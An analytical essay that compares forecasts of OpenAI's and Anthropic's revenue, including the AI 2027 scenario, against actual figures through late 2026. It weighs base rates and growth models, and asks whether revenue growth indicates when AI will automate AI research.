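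FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* describes a path from about $7 billion of annualized revenue in early 2025 to $99 billion in June 2027, with OpenAI standing in for OpenBrain. Its breakdown by product, in billions of dollars, adds up to slightly less.

| Product | Early 2025 | June 2027 | Growth factor over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
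| Assistants for office workers | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| Agents that replace workers | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125 |
| Total | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14.3 |

Total revenue grows about threefold a year on this path, but would only double each year without the agents. FutureSearch expected the agents to work as personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts, software engineers and researchers, and to cost a large fraction of a worker's salary. It concluded that nothing else could get OpenAI to $100 billion in time.

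FutureSearch also pointed out that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in yearly revenue has been falling by about 40% a decade. This is weak evidence, since a record time can only fall, and a few exceptional companies set it.

FutureSearch's emphasis on agents has held up well. Revenue surged in 2026 after coding agents improved, though Anthropic gained more than OpenAI did. FutureSearch's expectation of little growth from selling direct access to models has held up less well, since half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies that sell such access. The breakdown also omits advertising, but according to Mills, OpenAI projected in April 2026 that ads would bring in $100 billion by 2030, which is more than FutureSearch's total for all categories.

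FutureSearch's $99 billion figure assumed the scenario's AI progress, and FutureSearch did not present it as its best guess about the real world. In May 2025 it published a separate forecast without that assumption. It expected OpenAI's run rate to be $39 billion in mid-2027, with an 80% chance of falling between $11 billion and $70 billion. The $39 billion estimate required revenue to double each year. A FutureSearch forecaster interviewed for Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim* leaned toward the lower end of the company's forecasts, citing lawsuits, departing staff and strong competitors.

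OpenAI passed $39 billion by September 2026, at least nine months earlier than in the scenario. By that autumn, FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI had risen almost to the scenario's level. FutureSearch assumed a run rate of $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026 and growth of 20% to 25% a quarter after that, for a total of $91 billion to $106 billion by mid-2027. The stall in October and November has made that year-end figure very unlikely. If OpenAI ends the year at $50 billion and then grows at those rates, it will reach only $72 billion to $78 billion by mid-2027.

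### The argument over two data points

Critics attacked the revenue path soon after the scenario appeared. One reader objected that the supposed trend of tripling every year seemed to rest on only two data points from one company, OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024.

One of the forecasters conceded that the record covered only about two years, but pointed out that Epoch AI had collected several figures for each year. The forecaster mainly argued that, regardless of the trend, revenue on that scale seemed plausible if AI became as capable as it does in the story, because ordinary subscription services already bring in around $100 billion. In another exchange, a member of the team agreed that $140 billion was not a good middle estimate for 2027 for anyone who didn't assume AI would become that capable.

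*Comments on “AI 2027”* made a different objection, that OpenBrain's revenue of $140 billion in 2027 was well above OpenAI's own forecast of just over $125 billion for 2029. The forecasters answered that OpenBrain represents whichever developer is earning the most, rather than OpenAI specifically. The highest of several uncertain figures will usually be higher than any one chosen in advance.

The first critic was right that the evidence was thin. In later figures from Epoch AI (2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at least threefold a year. This is better evidence than two data points, but it still comes from two companies selling similar products during the same boom.

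The forecasters' choice of the highest earner mattered, because Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. Their defense based on AI's abilities looks weaker, because it treated the revenue as a result of very fast progress. Through 2025, the revenue arrived on schedule even though AI progressed more slowly than in the story. Developers evidently didn't need AI as good as OpenBrain's to earn as much as OpenBrain. We don't yet know whether they could earn $140 billion in a year without AI that good.

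### How the scenario has scored

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published an assessment of its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares how fast each measure actually changed with how fast it changed in the scenario. The group estimates that progress overall was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, it had predicted a best score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5%.

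Revenue was one of the few measures that exceeded the scenario's predictions. OpenAI's revenue run rate had reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. Participants in a separate forecasting survey were much further off, underestimating the leading developers' combined revenue by about half.

The table updates the comparison, in billions of dollars. The 2026 revenue figures are estimates that assume both companies' run rates stay constant after the last reported month.

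| Measure | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 14 | about 13 | 4.6 |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| Revenue in 2026 | 35 or 45 | about 35 | about 53 |
| Run rate, end of 2026 | 50 or 55 | 50 (November) | 81 (October) |

OpenAI almost exactly matches the scenario's projection for the leading developer, except for the higher of the two revenue figures for 2026. Anthropic is well ahead of that projection, even excluding its cloud partners' share of sales.

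The grading combined revenue with the companies' market value, which gave some readers the impression that revenue is behind schedule. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, one of the graders explained that a score of 80% was the average of the two, and that revenue had moved further ahead since February. Market value is still lower than in the scenario, where a leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, or about 45 times its run rate. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore's article, or about 19 times its run rate. Investors are paying much less for each dollar of sales than in the scenario, which suggests they expect slower growth, lower profits or both.

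Later in 2026, the forecasters became more optimistic about the overall pace, putting it at 70% to 90%. They also estimated that the leading developer's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's earlier tenfold pace, because they expected growth to slow soon. Growth slowed more than they expected, to about 2.4-fold a year between the end of July and the end of October.

The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast of this kind. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Because governments hold back the most capable models in this scenario, developers' revenue in it would be a poor guide to how fast revenue would grow without such limits.

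### What OpenAI projected

Companies seeking investors have a reason to be optimistic, so outsiders often assume that their projections are too high. In April 2025, *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called OpenAI's projection of $129 billion in revenue for 2029 "fantasy". OpenAI's revenue had been less than $4 billion in 2024 and would have to double every year for five years to reach that figure.

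The early part of that projection was cautious. A few weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI expected $12.7 billion in revenue in 2025 and $29.4 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure was about right, and the 2026 figure will probably be about $5 billion too low.

By the fall of 2025, most estimates had OpenAI reaching $100 billion in annual revenue in 2028 or 2029. Asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that it could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). SiliconANGLE (2025) concluded that Altman meant a run rate, which is an easier target than a full year's sales. To reach a $100 billion run rate by the end of 2027, OpenAI would have to double its November 2026 run rate in thirteen months.

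The long-term revenue projections kept rising. In February 2026, OpenAI was projecting more than $280 billion for 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). If the $100 billion advertising projection is also right, ads would supply more than a third of that.

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its revenue run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina. The report came a day after the news that the run rate was closer to $50 billion than $70 billion. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) presents the target as an attempt to calm investors.

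OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have brought it to about $63 billion by then, so the gap matches the reported shortfall of 20% against the company's expectations. To reach $70 billion, OpenAI would now have to grow 40% in December alone. SiliconANGLE had reported a year earlier that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had never seen OpenAI fall short of a business plan, but it now seems about to do so.

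OpenAI may have met its early revenue projections while using up far more cash than it planned. In November 2025, it expected to use up cash equal to 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027, according to Fortune (2025). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) puts the 2026 amount at $45 billion, which would be nearly 130% of OpenAI's likely revenue that year. The article describes its figures as unverified, including the $105 billion of revenue in its title.

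### What Anthropic projected

Anthropic has underestimated its revenue by much more. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion at the end of 2026, or $26 billion in its optimistic case. Its run rate passed $26 billion by the end of March 2026 and reached $81 billion in October, more than three times the optimistic figure.

Anthropic's expectations for later years rose accordingly. In November 2025, The Information reported that the company projected as much as $70 billion of revenue in 2028. By August 2026, the projection for 2028 was $190 billion to $200 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). Bankers used that projection to value the company, which was unusual because 2028 was still two years away.

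Projections made a few weeks ahead have been much closer to actual revenue. 凤凰网's *“史上最大”IPO 筹备中，消息称Anthropic预估2028年营收可达1900亿-2000亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's revenue forecast for the second quarter of 2026 as at least $10.9 billion. Anthropic booked $11.56 billion that quarter.

Outside forecasters on Metaculus were also cautious, giving a 54% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027 (*Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B*, 2025). Anthropic would now reach that figure if its run rate rose to $100 billion by the end of 2026, as sources told Reuters it would, and stayed there through 2027.

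Most of these misses have the same cause, the surge in demand for coding agents in 2026, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters underestimate AI revenue. A forecast made after that surge, such as OpenAI's for the end of the year, could just as easily be too high.

### The growth still required

The table shows the steady annual revenue growth needed to meet each projection, starting from OpenAI's $50 billion run rate at the end of November 2026 or Anthropic's $81 billion run rate at the end of October. Where a projection is for a whole year, sales over that year must add up to the projected figure.

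The growth rate that AI 2027 requires depends almost entirely on which company stands in for OpenBrain. OpenAI would have to grow nearly fivefold a year, but Anthropic could reach $140 billion in 2027 by growing 2.2-fold a year, because its surge in 2026 put it ahead of the scenario. Only OpenAI would need to at least triple its revenue, and only to meet a target in 2027. Every company projection for 2028 or later requires revenue to less than double each year, although most still require more than 45% a year, the threshold for the fastest category in *The Base Rate Book*.

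| Projection | Date made | Company | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project forecasters' estimate of current growth | Mid-2026 | Leading developer | 5–7 |
| AI 2027: $140 billion in 2027 | April 2025 | OpenAI | 4.9 |
| FutureSearch: run rate of $99 billion in June 2027 | 2025 | OpenAI | 3.2 |
| Unverified projection: $105 billion in 2027 | December 2026 | OpenAI | 3.2 |
| FutureSearch: 20–25% growth a quarter in early 2027 | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | 2.1–2.4 |
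| AI 2027: $140 billion in 2027 | April 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 |
| Altman: run rate of $100 billion by the end of 2027 | Fall 2025 | OpenAI | 1.9 |
| $190–200 billion in 2028 | August 2026 | Anthropic | 1.7 |
| $280 billion in 2030 | February 2026 | OpenAI | 1.6 |
| $100 billion in 2028 | Fall 2025 | OpenAI | 1.5 |
| $129 billion in 2029 | April 2025 | OpenAI | 1.4 |

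## How should base rates and the AI record be combined?

The record of other companies makes several more years of tripling very unlikely, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already grown faster for longer than that record would have suggested. A reasonable forecast therefore has their growth slowing, but more gradually than is usual for companies of their size. Under illustrative assumptions like these, their combined revenue run rate rises from about $130 billion in late 2026 to between $0.55 trillion and $1.5 trillion in late 2030, compared with $10.5 trillion if it kept tripling every year.

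### Which companies are a fair comparison?

Mauboussin and colleagues distinguish an "inside view", which starts from a forecaster's own knowledge of a company, from an "outside view", which starts from how often similar companies have succeeded. They argue that executives and investors give the outside view too little weight.

Base rates make sustained tripling look unlikely, because fast growth gets rarer as companies get larger. In one study's data, no company with more than $50 billion of sales averaged even 45% growth a year over three years. Even 20% a year, a tenth of the growth in a tripling, is hard to sustain. MOI Global's *A World of Accelerating Growth* (2022) reports from the same study that only 18.1% of the smallest companies averaged more than 20% a year for ten years. The data end in 2015, though, and Nvidia's sales have since grown 3.5-fold in two years, from about $46 billion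 in 2015 dollars.

Countries follow a similar pattern. Pritchett and Summers (2014) warned in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* that abnormally rapid growth rarely lasts and that economic forecasters extrapolate it anyway. They had China and India in mind. China's growth has since slowed considerably, but India's mostly hasn't, apart from the pandemic.

The argument against these comparisons is that the two AI developers have already outperformed the base rates for three years. Early in 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that both companies expected to fall below their trends that year. OpenAI did, but Anthropic grew faster than before.

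Anthropic's customers have also increased their spending much faster than customers of ordinary software companies, so Anthropic would be a very odd member of that reference class. *Scaling to $100 Million* (D'Onofrio and Ding, 2021) examined cloud software companies backed by the investment firm Bessemer. On average, customers of the smallest companies were spending 140% of what they had spent a year earlier, and customers of the larger ones 120%. At Anthropic the figure was about 900% in the third quarter of 2026.

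A narrower reference class would fit AI developers better but would contain hardly any cases. There are thousands of records for large companies, but most of these companies sell mature products. Only a handful of companies have had surges like Google's or Nvidia's. The class of leading AI developers has two members, and their future is what we are trying to predict.

One compromise is to let past data decide how much weight a company's own recent growth deserves. For large listed companies, the correlation of 0.30 between one year's growth and the next implies growth of about 64% after a tripling. Point Nine's *Persistence and predictability of SaaS growth*, by a venture investor in software start-ups, found a correlation of 0.54 among 75 listed software companies. The best-fitting line through its data was

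next year's growth = 0.43 × this year's growth + 21 percentage points

For a company that has just grown 200%, that gives growth of 107%. The combined run rate in late 2027 would be $213 billion by the first method and $269 billion by the second, while a tripling would need $390 billion. So the choice of reference class greatly affects the forecast of AI revenue, but has much less effect on whether we should expect it to triple again.

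### Selection of extreme cases

People ask whether AI revenue can keep tripling because they have seen it triple. Few ask about the smaller independent AI developers, which all had run rates below $1 billion when last reported, according to You and Bye. Companies chosen for their extreme growth will, on average, grow more slowly afterward.

The strength of this regression to the mean depends on how much of the growth was luck. Suppose the average company has a log growth rate of 0.05, and half the variation between companies is lasting and half is luck that changes every year. A company that triples has a log growth rate of 1.10, which is 1.05 above average. The best estimate for its next year keeps half of that excess, which gives a log growth rate of about 0.57, or a growth factor of 1.8.

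In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a May 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in a single quarter, a pace of about 80-fold a year. The commenter expected growth to slow within months but wondered how long it would stay above tenfold. Over the three months to the end of October, the pace was 2.4-fold a year. A skeptic in the same debate had offered to bet that Anthropic would not reach a run rate of $125 billion by the end of 2026. To reach that, Anthropic would have to grow 54% over November and December combined.

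Even companies known for fast growth rarely repeat it. *On the consequences of firm growth* cites a count showing that only 69 companies appeared more than once in 22 years of *Inc.* magazine's rankings of fast-growing companies.

Luck matters more where early success makes later success more likely. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which the most successful competitors tend to come from such settings, where an early lucky break can outweigh merit. AI has this kind of feedback loop, since revenue pays for the computing power that improves the next model. Anthropic's rise is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear that the company is better than its rivals. But the loop could also keep revenue growing, whichever company benefits.

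Selection bias is a reason to discount only the growth that happened before anyone singled the companies out. AI 2027 was already extrapolating OpenAI's revenue in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its search for precedents that October, so the growth since then is fresh evidence. Combining the two companies' revenue also avoids choosing the winner afterward. Selection among technologies is still a problem, because forecasters would now be studying the revenue of headset makers if virtual reality had taken off instead.

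### Projecting revenue to 2030

The table applies the growth-retention formula to a combined run rate of $130 billion and growth of 200%. The values of r, the share of growth retained each year, are illustrative.

| Late in the year | Continued tripling | Growth, r = 0.7 | Run rate, r = 0.7 | Growth, r = 0.5 | Run rate, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $130 billion | 200% | $130 billion | 200% | $130 billion |
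| 2027 | $390 billion | 140% | $312 billion | 100% | $260 billion |
| 2028 | $1.17 trillion | 98% | $618 billion | 50% | $390 billion |
| 2029 | $3.51 trillion | 69% | $1.04 trillion | 25% | $488 billion |
| 2030 | $10.5 trillion | 48% | $1.54 trillion | 12.5% | $548 billion |

Tripling gives only a quarter more revenue than 70% retention after one year, but almost seven times as much in 2030. Even the lowest path averages 55% growth a year over the first three years, which is more than any company with over $50 billion of sales achieved in the records to 2015.

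Software investors have measured higher retention. D'Onofrio and Ding found about 70% among private cloud companies and about 80% among listed ones, but acknowledge that Bessemer's investments are not a random sample. Scale Venture Partners puts retention at 80% to 85% for the best software companies once they pass about $10 million of revenue, and uses 82% in its calculations. Point Nine found medians of 89% among listed software companies and 75% among 29 companies in its mostly early-stage portfolio.

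*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes a rule that implies much slower growth. Data from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies suggest that growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. A tripling is 1.58 doublings, so a company that has just tripled its revenue, growing 200%, would grow between 67% and 105% the next year.

| Basis for the fade | Share of growth retained | Combined run rate in late 2030 |
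|---|---|---|
| Point Nine, listed companies | 89% | $5.1 trillion |
| Scale Venture Partners, best companies | 82% | $3.2 trillion |
| D'Onofrio and Ding, listed companies | 80% | $2.8 trillion |
| Point Nine, own portfolio | 75% | $2.1 trillion |
| D'Onofrio and Ding, private companies | 70% | $1.5 trillion |
| ICONIQ rule | 33–53% in the first year | $0.48–0.95 trillion |
| Large listed companies, correlation of 0.30 | 32% in the first year | $0.31 trillion |

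The illustrative 70% is thus at the bottom of the software investors' range, and 50% is within the range of the ICONIQ rule. The top row probably overstates what very fast growers retain, because its median comes mainly from companies with ordinary growth, which have less growth to lose. The line fitted to the same companies implies that a company growing 37% keeps all of its growth, while one growing 200% keeps only 54%. Following that line to 2030 gives about $1 trillion instead of $5.1 trillion. Point Nine also distrusts the line, because it explains less than a third of the variation.

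Real growth also varies much more from year to year than the formula suggests. Of the 218 year-to-year comparisons in the listed sample, only 71 had retention between 80% and 100%, and in more than a third growth sped up. A single year of faster growth at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not refute the idea that growth is fading.

The starting rate matters about as much as retention. The combined run rate grew by about 330% in the first ten months of 2026. Starting from that rate, 70% retention gives $4.4 trillion in late 2030 and 50% gives $1.1 trillion. Starting instead from October's pace of about 8% a month, or roughly 150% a year, lowers the results to $0.95 trillion and $0.41 trillion respectively.

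### One surge or several?

You and Bye offer two interpretations of the acceleration in 2026. One is that it may have been a single surge, which began when coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT produced a similar surge, which took OpenAI from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023 and then faded. If coding agents follow the same course, growth will slow once most of the programmers who want them have them.

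The other reading is that AI revenue grows in a series of S-curves. An S-curve starts out exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. In its simplest form,

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − revenue ÷ ceiling)

so growth has fallen by half when revenue is halfway to the ceiling. If a new capability opens a larger market before the old one fills up, total revenue can keep growing fast. The next thresholds might be agents that complete large projects, or agents that do office work outside programming. Nobody knows how many there are.

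Other technologies have grown in this way. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each improving until it reached its limits. The record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. On a smaller scale, D'Onofrio and Ding found that leading software companies renew their growth with "second act" products, such as the payments and loans Toast added to its sales terminals for restaurants.

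Fitting an S-curve to the revenue figures can't show where revenue will level off. A curve through the combined run rates at the start of 2026, the end of March and the end of July levels off at about $145 billion. Replacing the corrected July figure of $95 billion with the $105 billion that You and Bye originally used raises the ceiling to about $230 billion. By the end of October, revenue was already at 90% of the lower ceiling and had grown about 8% that month, while the curve implied less than 5%.

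Astral Codex Ten collects cases in which experts said too early that a trend was flattening. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that growth in solar power was about to level off, and it didn't. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to a measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the next model exceeded the curve's prediction.

Whether AI revenue follows one S-curve or many depends largely on how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from wider adoption, which tends to slow sooner. Adoption alone can still add a lot of revenue. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops completely, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

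The two sources of growth are hard to separate in the accounts. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* had already noted that business products were supplying an increasing share of the company's revenue. A business may sign up because the models have improved or because it was slow to adopt them. Even Anthropic's ninefold growth in spending by existing customers could have either source, since a customer can spend more by giving Claude to more employees or by giving it longer tasks.

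OpenAI's stall after a poorly received model suggests that model quality matters, unless its customers moved to Anthropic. A better test would be whether revenue from a model keeps rising long after its release, when only adoption can explain the increase.

### How long should a trend last?

For a trend whose causes are a complete mystery, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law: expect it to go on for about as long as it has lasted already. In the version that the post uses,

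chance of lasting at least t more years = T ÷ (T + t)

where T is the trend's age in years. Combined AI revenue has been at least tripling each year for about three years. Lindy's law gives it a 75% chance of doing so for another year and a 43% chance of doing so for another four, through late 2030.

In the debate *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, the skeptic objected that Lindy's law is a rule of thumb from comedians guessing how long a show would run. Someone who applied it every day would always conclude that the show was half over, even on closing night. The skeptic also argued that the law fails for share prices, and that extrapolating a trend without explaining its cause is no evidence.

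That last claim goes too far, since forecasters of solar power would have done better by extrapolating the past trend. A more important objection here is that we know how revenue has grown at thousands of companies, and growth usually slowed as they got larger. The 43% figure doesn't account for this evidence, so it is best treated as an upper limit.

### The size of the world economy

You and Bye estimate that generative AI as a whole takes in about a thousandth of the world's output. Tripling every year is roughly a tenfold increase every two years, so revenue would grow a thousandfold, matching today's world economy, in about six years. The answer is almost the same, 6.1 years, if we start from $130 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone and take world output as $111 trillion.

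They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. It assumes nothing slows the growth, but they think it natural to expect products to mature and adoption to level off. They also leave open how AI revenue would translate into economic output. The two differ because output includes only the value added at each stage, while revenue includes sales of AI to other businesses, which can be part of the cost of another product.

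The size of the world economy would start to constrain AI revenue growth well before the sixth tripling. If the world economy grew at its 2010s average of 3.2% a year, it would add about $3.5 trillion a year. On the tripling path, AI revenue would rise by $7 trillion in the year to late 2030, twice that amount.

The skeptic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the calculation proved nothing, because any growing business eventually outgrows the economy on paper. The skeptic's example was Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain whose revenue rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, a trend that would supposedly carry it past the US economy within 30 years. But the chain grew 16% a year, and at that rate it would take about 60. This weakens the comparison, because the chain would have to continue a three-year trend for about 60 years, while AI revenue would have to continue one for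 six. Six more years of tripling is still very unlikely, but it is not absurd in the way the sandwich forecast is.

### Updating on another tripling

If the combined run rate reaches $390 billion by late 2027, a forecaster can decide how much to update by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that AI is ordinary, so it resembles earlier products and its revenue growth fades. The second is that AI is exceptional, so each improvement opens large new markets and growth stays fast while the models improve.

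Say that another tripling has a 50% chance if AI is exceptional, since a shortage of chips or a weak model could still interrupt growth, and a 5% chance if it is ordinary. The 5% is generous compared with the historical record, because these companies start the year with a lot of momentum. Bayes' rule is then

odds after the tripling = odds before × (chance if exceptional ÷ chance if ordinary)

The likelihood ratio is 10. A forecaster who gives a 20% probability to AI being exceptional has odds of 1 to 4. A tripling of revenue raises those odds to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

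| Probability that AI is exceptional | Chance of a tripling by late 2027 | Probability after a tripling | Probability after no tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 7% | 34% | 3% |
| 20% | 14% | 71% | 12% |
| 50% | 28% | 91% | 34% |

After a year in which revenue tripled, one forecaster would put the probability that AI is exceptional at 9% and another at 91%. A year without a tripling would change their estimates much less, because even people who think AI is exceptional give a tripling only an even chance.

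The result also depends on how likely an ordinary product with this much momentum would be to triple. If that chance were 20%, the forecaster who began at 20% would rise only to 38%. If it were 1%, the same forecaster would rise to 93%.

Anyone's starting probability should already account for the growth since 2024. Tripling from $2 billion is less surprising than tripling from $130 billion, so the earlier years deserve less weight. Suppose an ordinary product had a 30% chance of tripling in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 10% in 2026, while an exceptional one had a 50% chance each year. Someone who thought at the start of 2024 that there was a 1% chance the product was exceptional would now be at about 22%, and someone who started at 10% would be at about 76%, so their estimates would still differ widely after three years of record growth.

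Four more triplings are also much less likely than one. With a starting probability of 20% that AI is exceptional, the chance of revenue tripling every year through late 2030 is about 1 in 80. Even for someone certain that AI is exceptional, the chance is only 6%, because each of the four triplings has a 50% chance. To reach the 43% that Lindy's law gives, a forecaster would have to be about 65% sure that AI is exceptional and also believe that exceptional growth has a 90% chance of continuing each year.

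## Does revenue growth tell us when AI will automate AI research?

Revenue growth is a rough guide to when AI will automate AI research. Revenue shows that AI does work people will pay for, and it helps fund the computing power behind later models. But a developer can sell more without getting closer to AI that does research by itself, and AI that speeds up research inside the company brings in no revenue. In November 2026 a prominent group of forecasters moved its date for automated AI research forward to 2027, although OpenAI's revenue had stalled and Anthropic's was growing more slowly than in the spring.

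### Extrapolating revenue to a date

The simplest method extends the revenue trend until AI earns most of the world's income. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this method to get a date of the end of 2031, but favors forecasting what drives revenue instead, because revenue trends often change.

The table repeats the calculation from the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of October 2026, about $131 billion.

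| Revenue level | Date if revenue doubles each year | If it triples | If it grows 4.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Late 2029 | Late 2028 | Spring 2028 |
| $10 trillion | Early 2033 | Late 2030 | Late 2029 |
| $100 trillion | Mid-2036 | Late 2032 | Mid-2031 |

The choice of revenue level matters as much as the growth rate, and it is especially unclear what level would correspond to automated AI research. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so AI could automate it long before taking over most other work. But AI revenue could also pass $1 trillion from advertising, customer service and routine programming while people still ran the research.

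Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* says that extending revenue growth with no slowdown implies AI will do all remote work within ten years. But the essay gives that only about a 30% chance, partly because AI systems seem to get slower and more expensive as tasks get longer and more complicated.

### Tying revenue to ability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a more careful version, which You and Bye cite as a model relating revenue to the automation of coding and research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, link revenue to AI's ability instead of to the calendar. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. So far, the leading developer's run rate has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

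run rate = present run rate × 10^((ECI − present ECI) ÷ 15)

The forecasters then guess what the leading developer's revenue will be when the Automated Coder arrives, and the formula converts that guess into an ECI score. A larger simulation estimates when AI will reach that score, accounting for the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers and the help AI gives them. A slowdown in building data centers would therefore delay the forecast date, but it would not change a simple extrapolation of past revenue.

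In August the index stood at 161 and was rising 15 points a year, so the formula implied that revenue would grow tenfold in a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the Automated Coder arrives when the leading developer has a run rate of $1 trillion. Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July. If revenue grows sixfold for every 15 points, it would reach $1 trillion after the index rises another 23 points. That would happen in early 2028 at 15 points a year, or late 2028 at 10. At the faster pace, a guess of $300 billion would give mid-2027, and $3 trillion would give autumn 2028.

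Revenue was one of three methods in the update. Another used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters' favorite was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. In its simplest form,

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months, in May 2028.

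All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and they concede they may have been biased toward confirming what they already believed. They gave uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift would mean AI had replaced human coders.

### Where revenue and ability part

Revenue is the price of AI multiplied by the amount customers use, and either can change while the models stay the same. If a developer halves its prices and customers then use three times as much, revenue rises 50%. If a rival forces prices down by 90%, usage has to grow tenfold to keep revenue level. One reader of the August update pointed out that if enough developers had comparable models, competition could hold revenue down even as AI became arbitrarily capable.

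Revenue can also grow faster than AI models' abilities. Another reader trusted the revenue method least of the three, arguing that much of 2026's revenue came from companies' trial projects and from deals in which suppliers financed their own customers. Those sales can grow even if the models don't improve, as can sales to companies only now adopting tools their competitors have used for a year.

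Computing power limits revenue too, because the chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. In April 2026, in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters replied that extending past trends put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion by the end of the year. They found this hard to imagine because Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI. To get there, Anthropic would have to take chips away from research or earn much more from each one. Anthropic was at $81 billion by the end of October, so the trend turned out to be a good guide. If some of that growth came at the expense of research, it delayed automated research even though the higher revenue made it look closer.

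AI can also speed up a developer's research without raising its revenue. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year by running AI models for customers, and moves a tenth of its chips from that work to AI agents that do its own research. It gives up about $1 billion of revenue, and its research speeds up. A developer can also use a new model internally for months before releasing it, as the fictional OpenBrain does in AI 2027. Outsiders see revenue from the model only after it goes on sale, and the full amount only once customers have reorganized their work around it.

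Revenue has been a poor gauge of research automation so far. According to Second Thoughts, in early 2026 uplift, or how much AI speeds up progress, was only 17% of what AI 2027's forecasters had predicted for that point. Revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction, though averaging it with the companies' market value brought the figure down to 80%. By November, the forecasters thought AI was speeding up progress more than their scenario had predicted for that point. Revenue showed little sign of either the shortfall or the recovery. The uplift figures are rough estimates, though, and some of the change may come from better measurement.

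A second check uses an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined internal data and interviewed staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that an internal index of the company's models, similar to ECI, rose about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that. If every 15 points multiplied revenue by 10, 29 points would multiply it by 86. Anthropic's booked revenue grew only about twelvefold in roughly the same period. Part of the gap may be because the index covers models that customers couldn't yet buy.

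Software developers' usage also seems to respond less to better models than it used to. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point gain in a measure of model intelligence now goes with 20% more traffic, compared with nearly 69% in late 2025. Revenue can grow faster than traffic if AI companies charge more per request, but the estimate suggests that the tenfold rule may not last.

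The forecasters themselves warn that their formula leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers, and they tried to allow for this by assuming slower growth. Revenue is still worth considering, because getting customers to spend $131 billion a year on something that doesn't work is much harder than getting high test scores by training for the tests. High revenue is therefore decent evidence of useful AI, though a developer with low revenue may still have capable AI that it uses privately.

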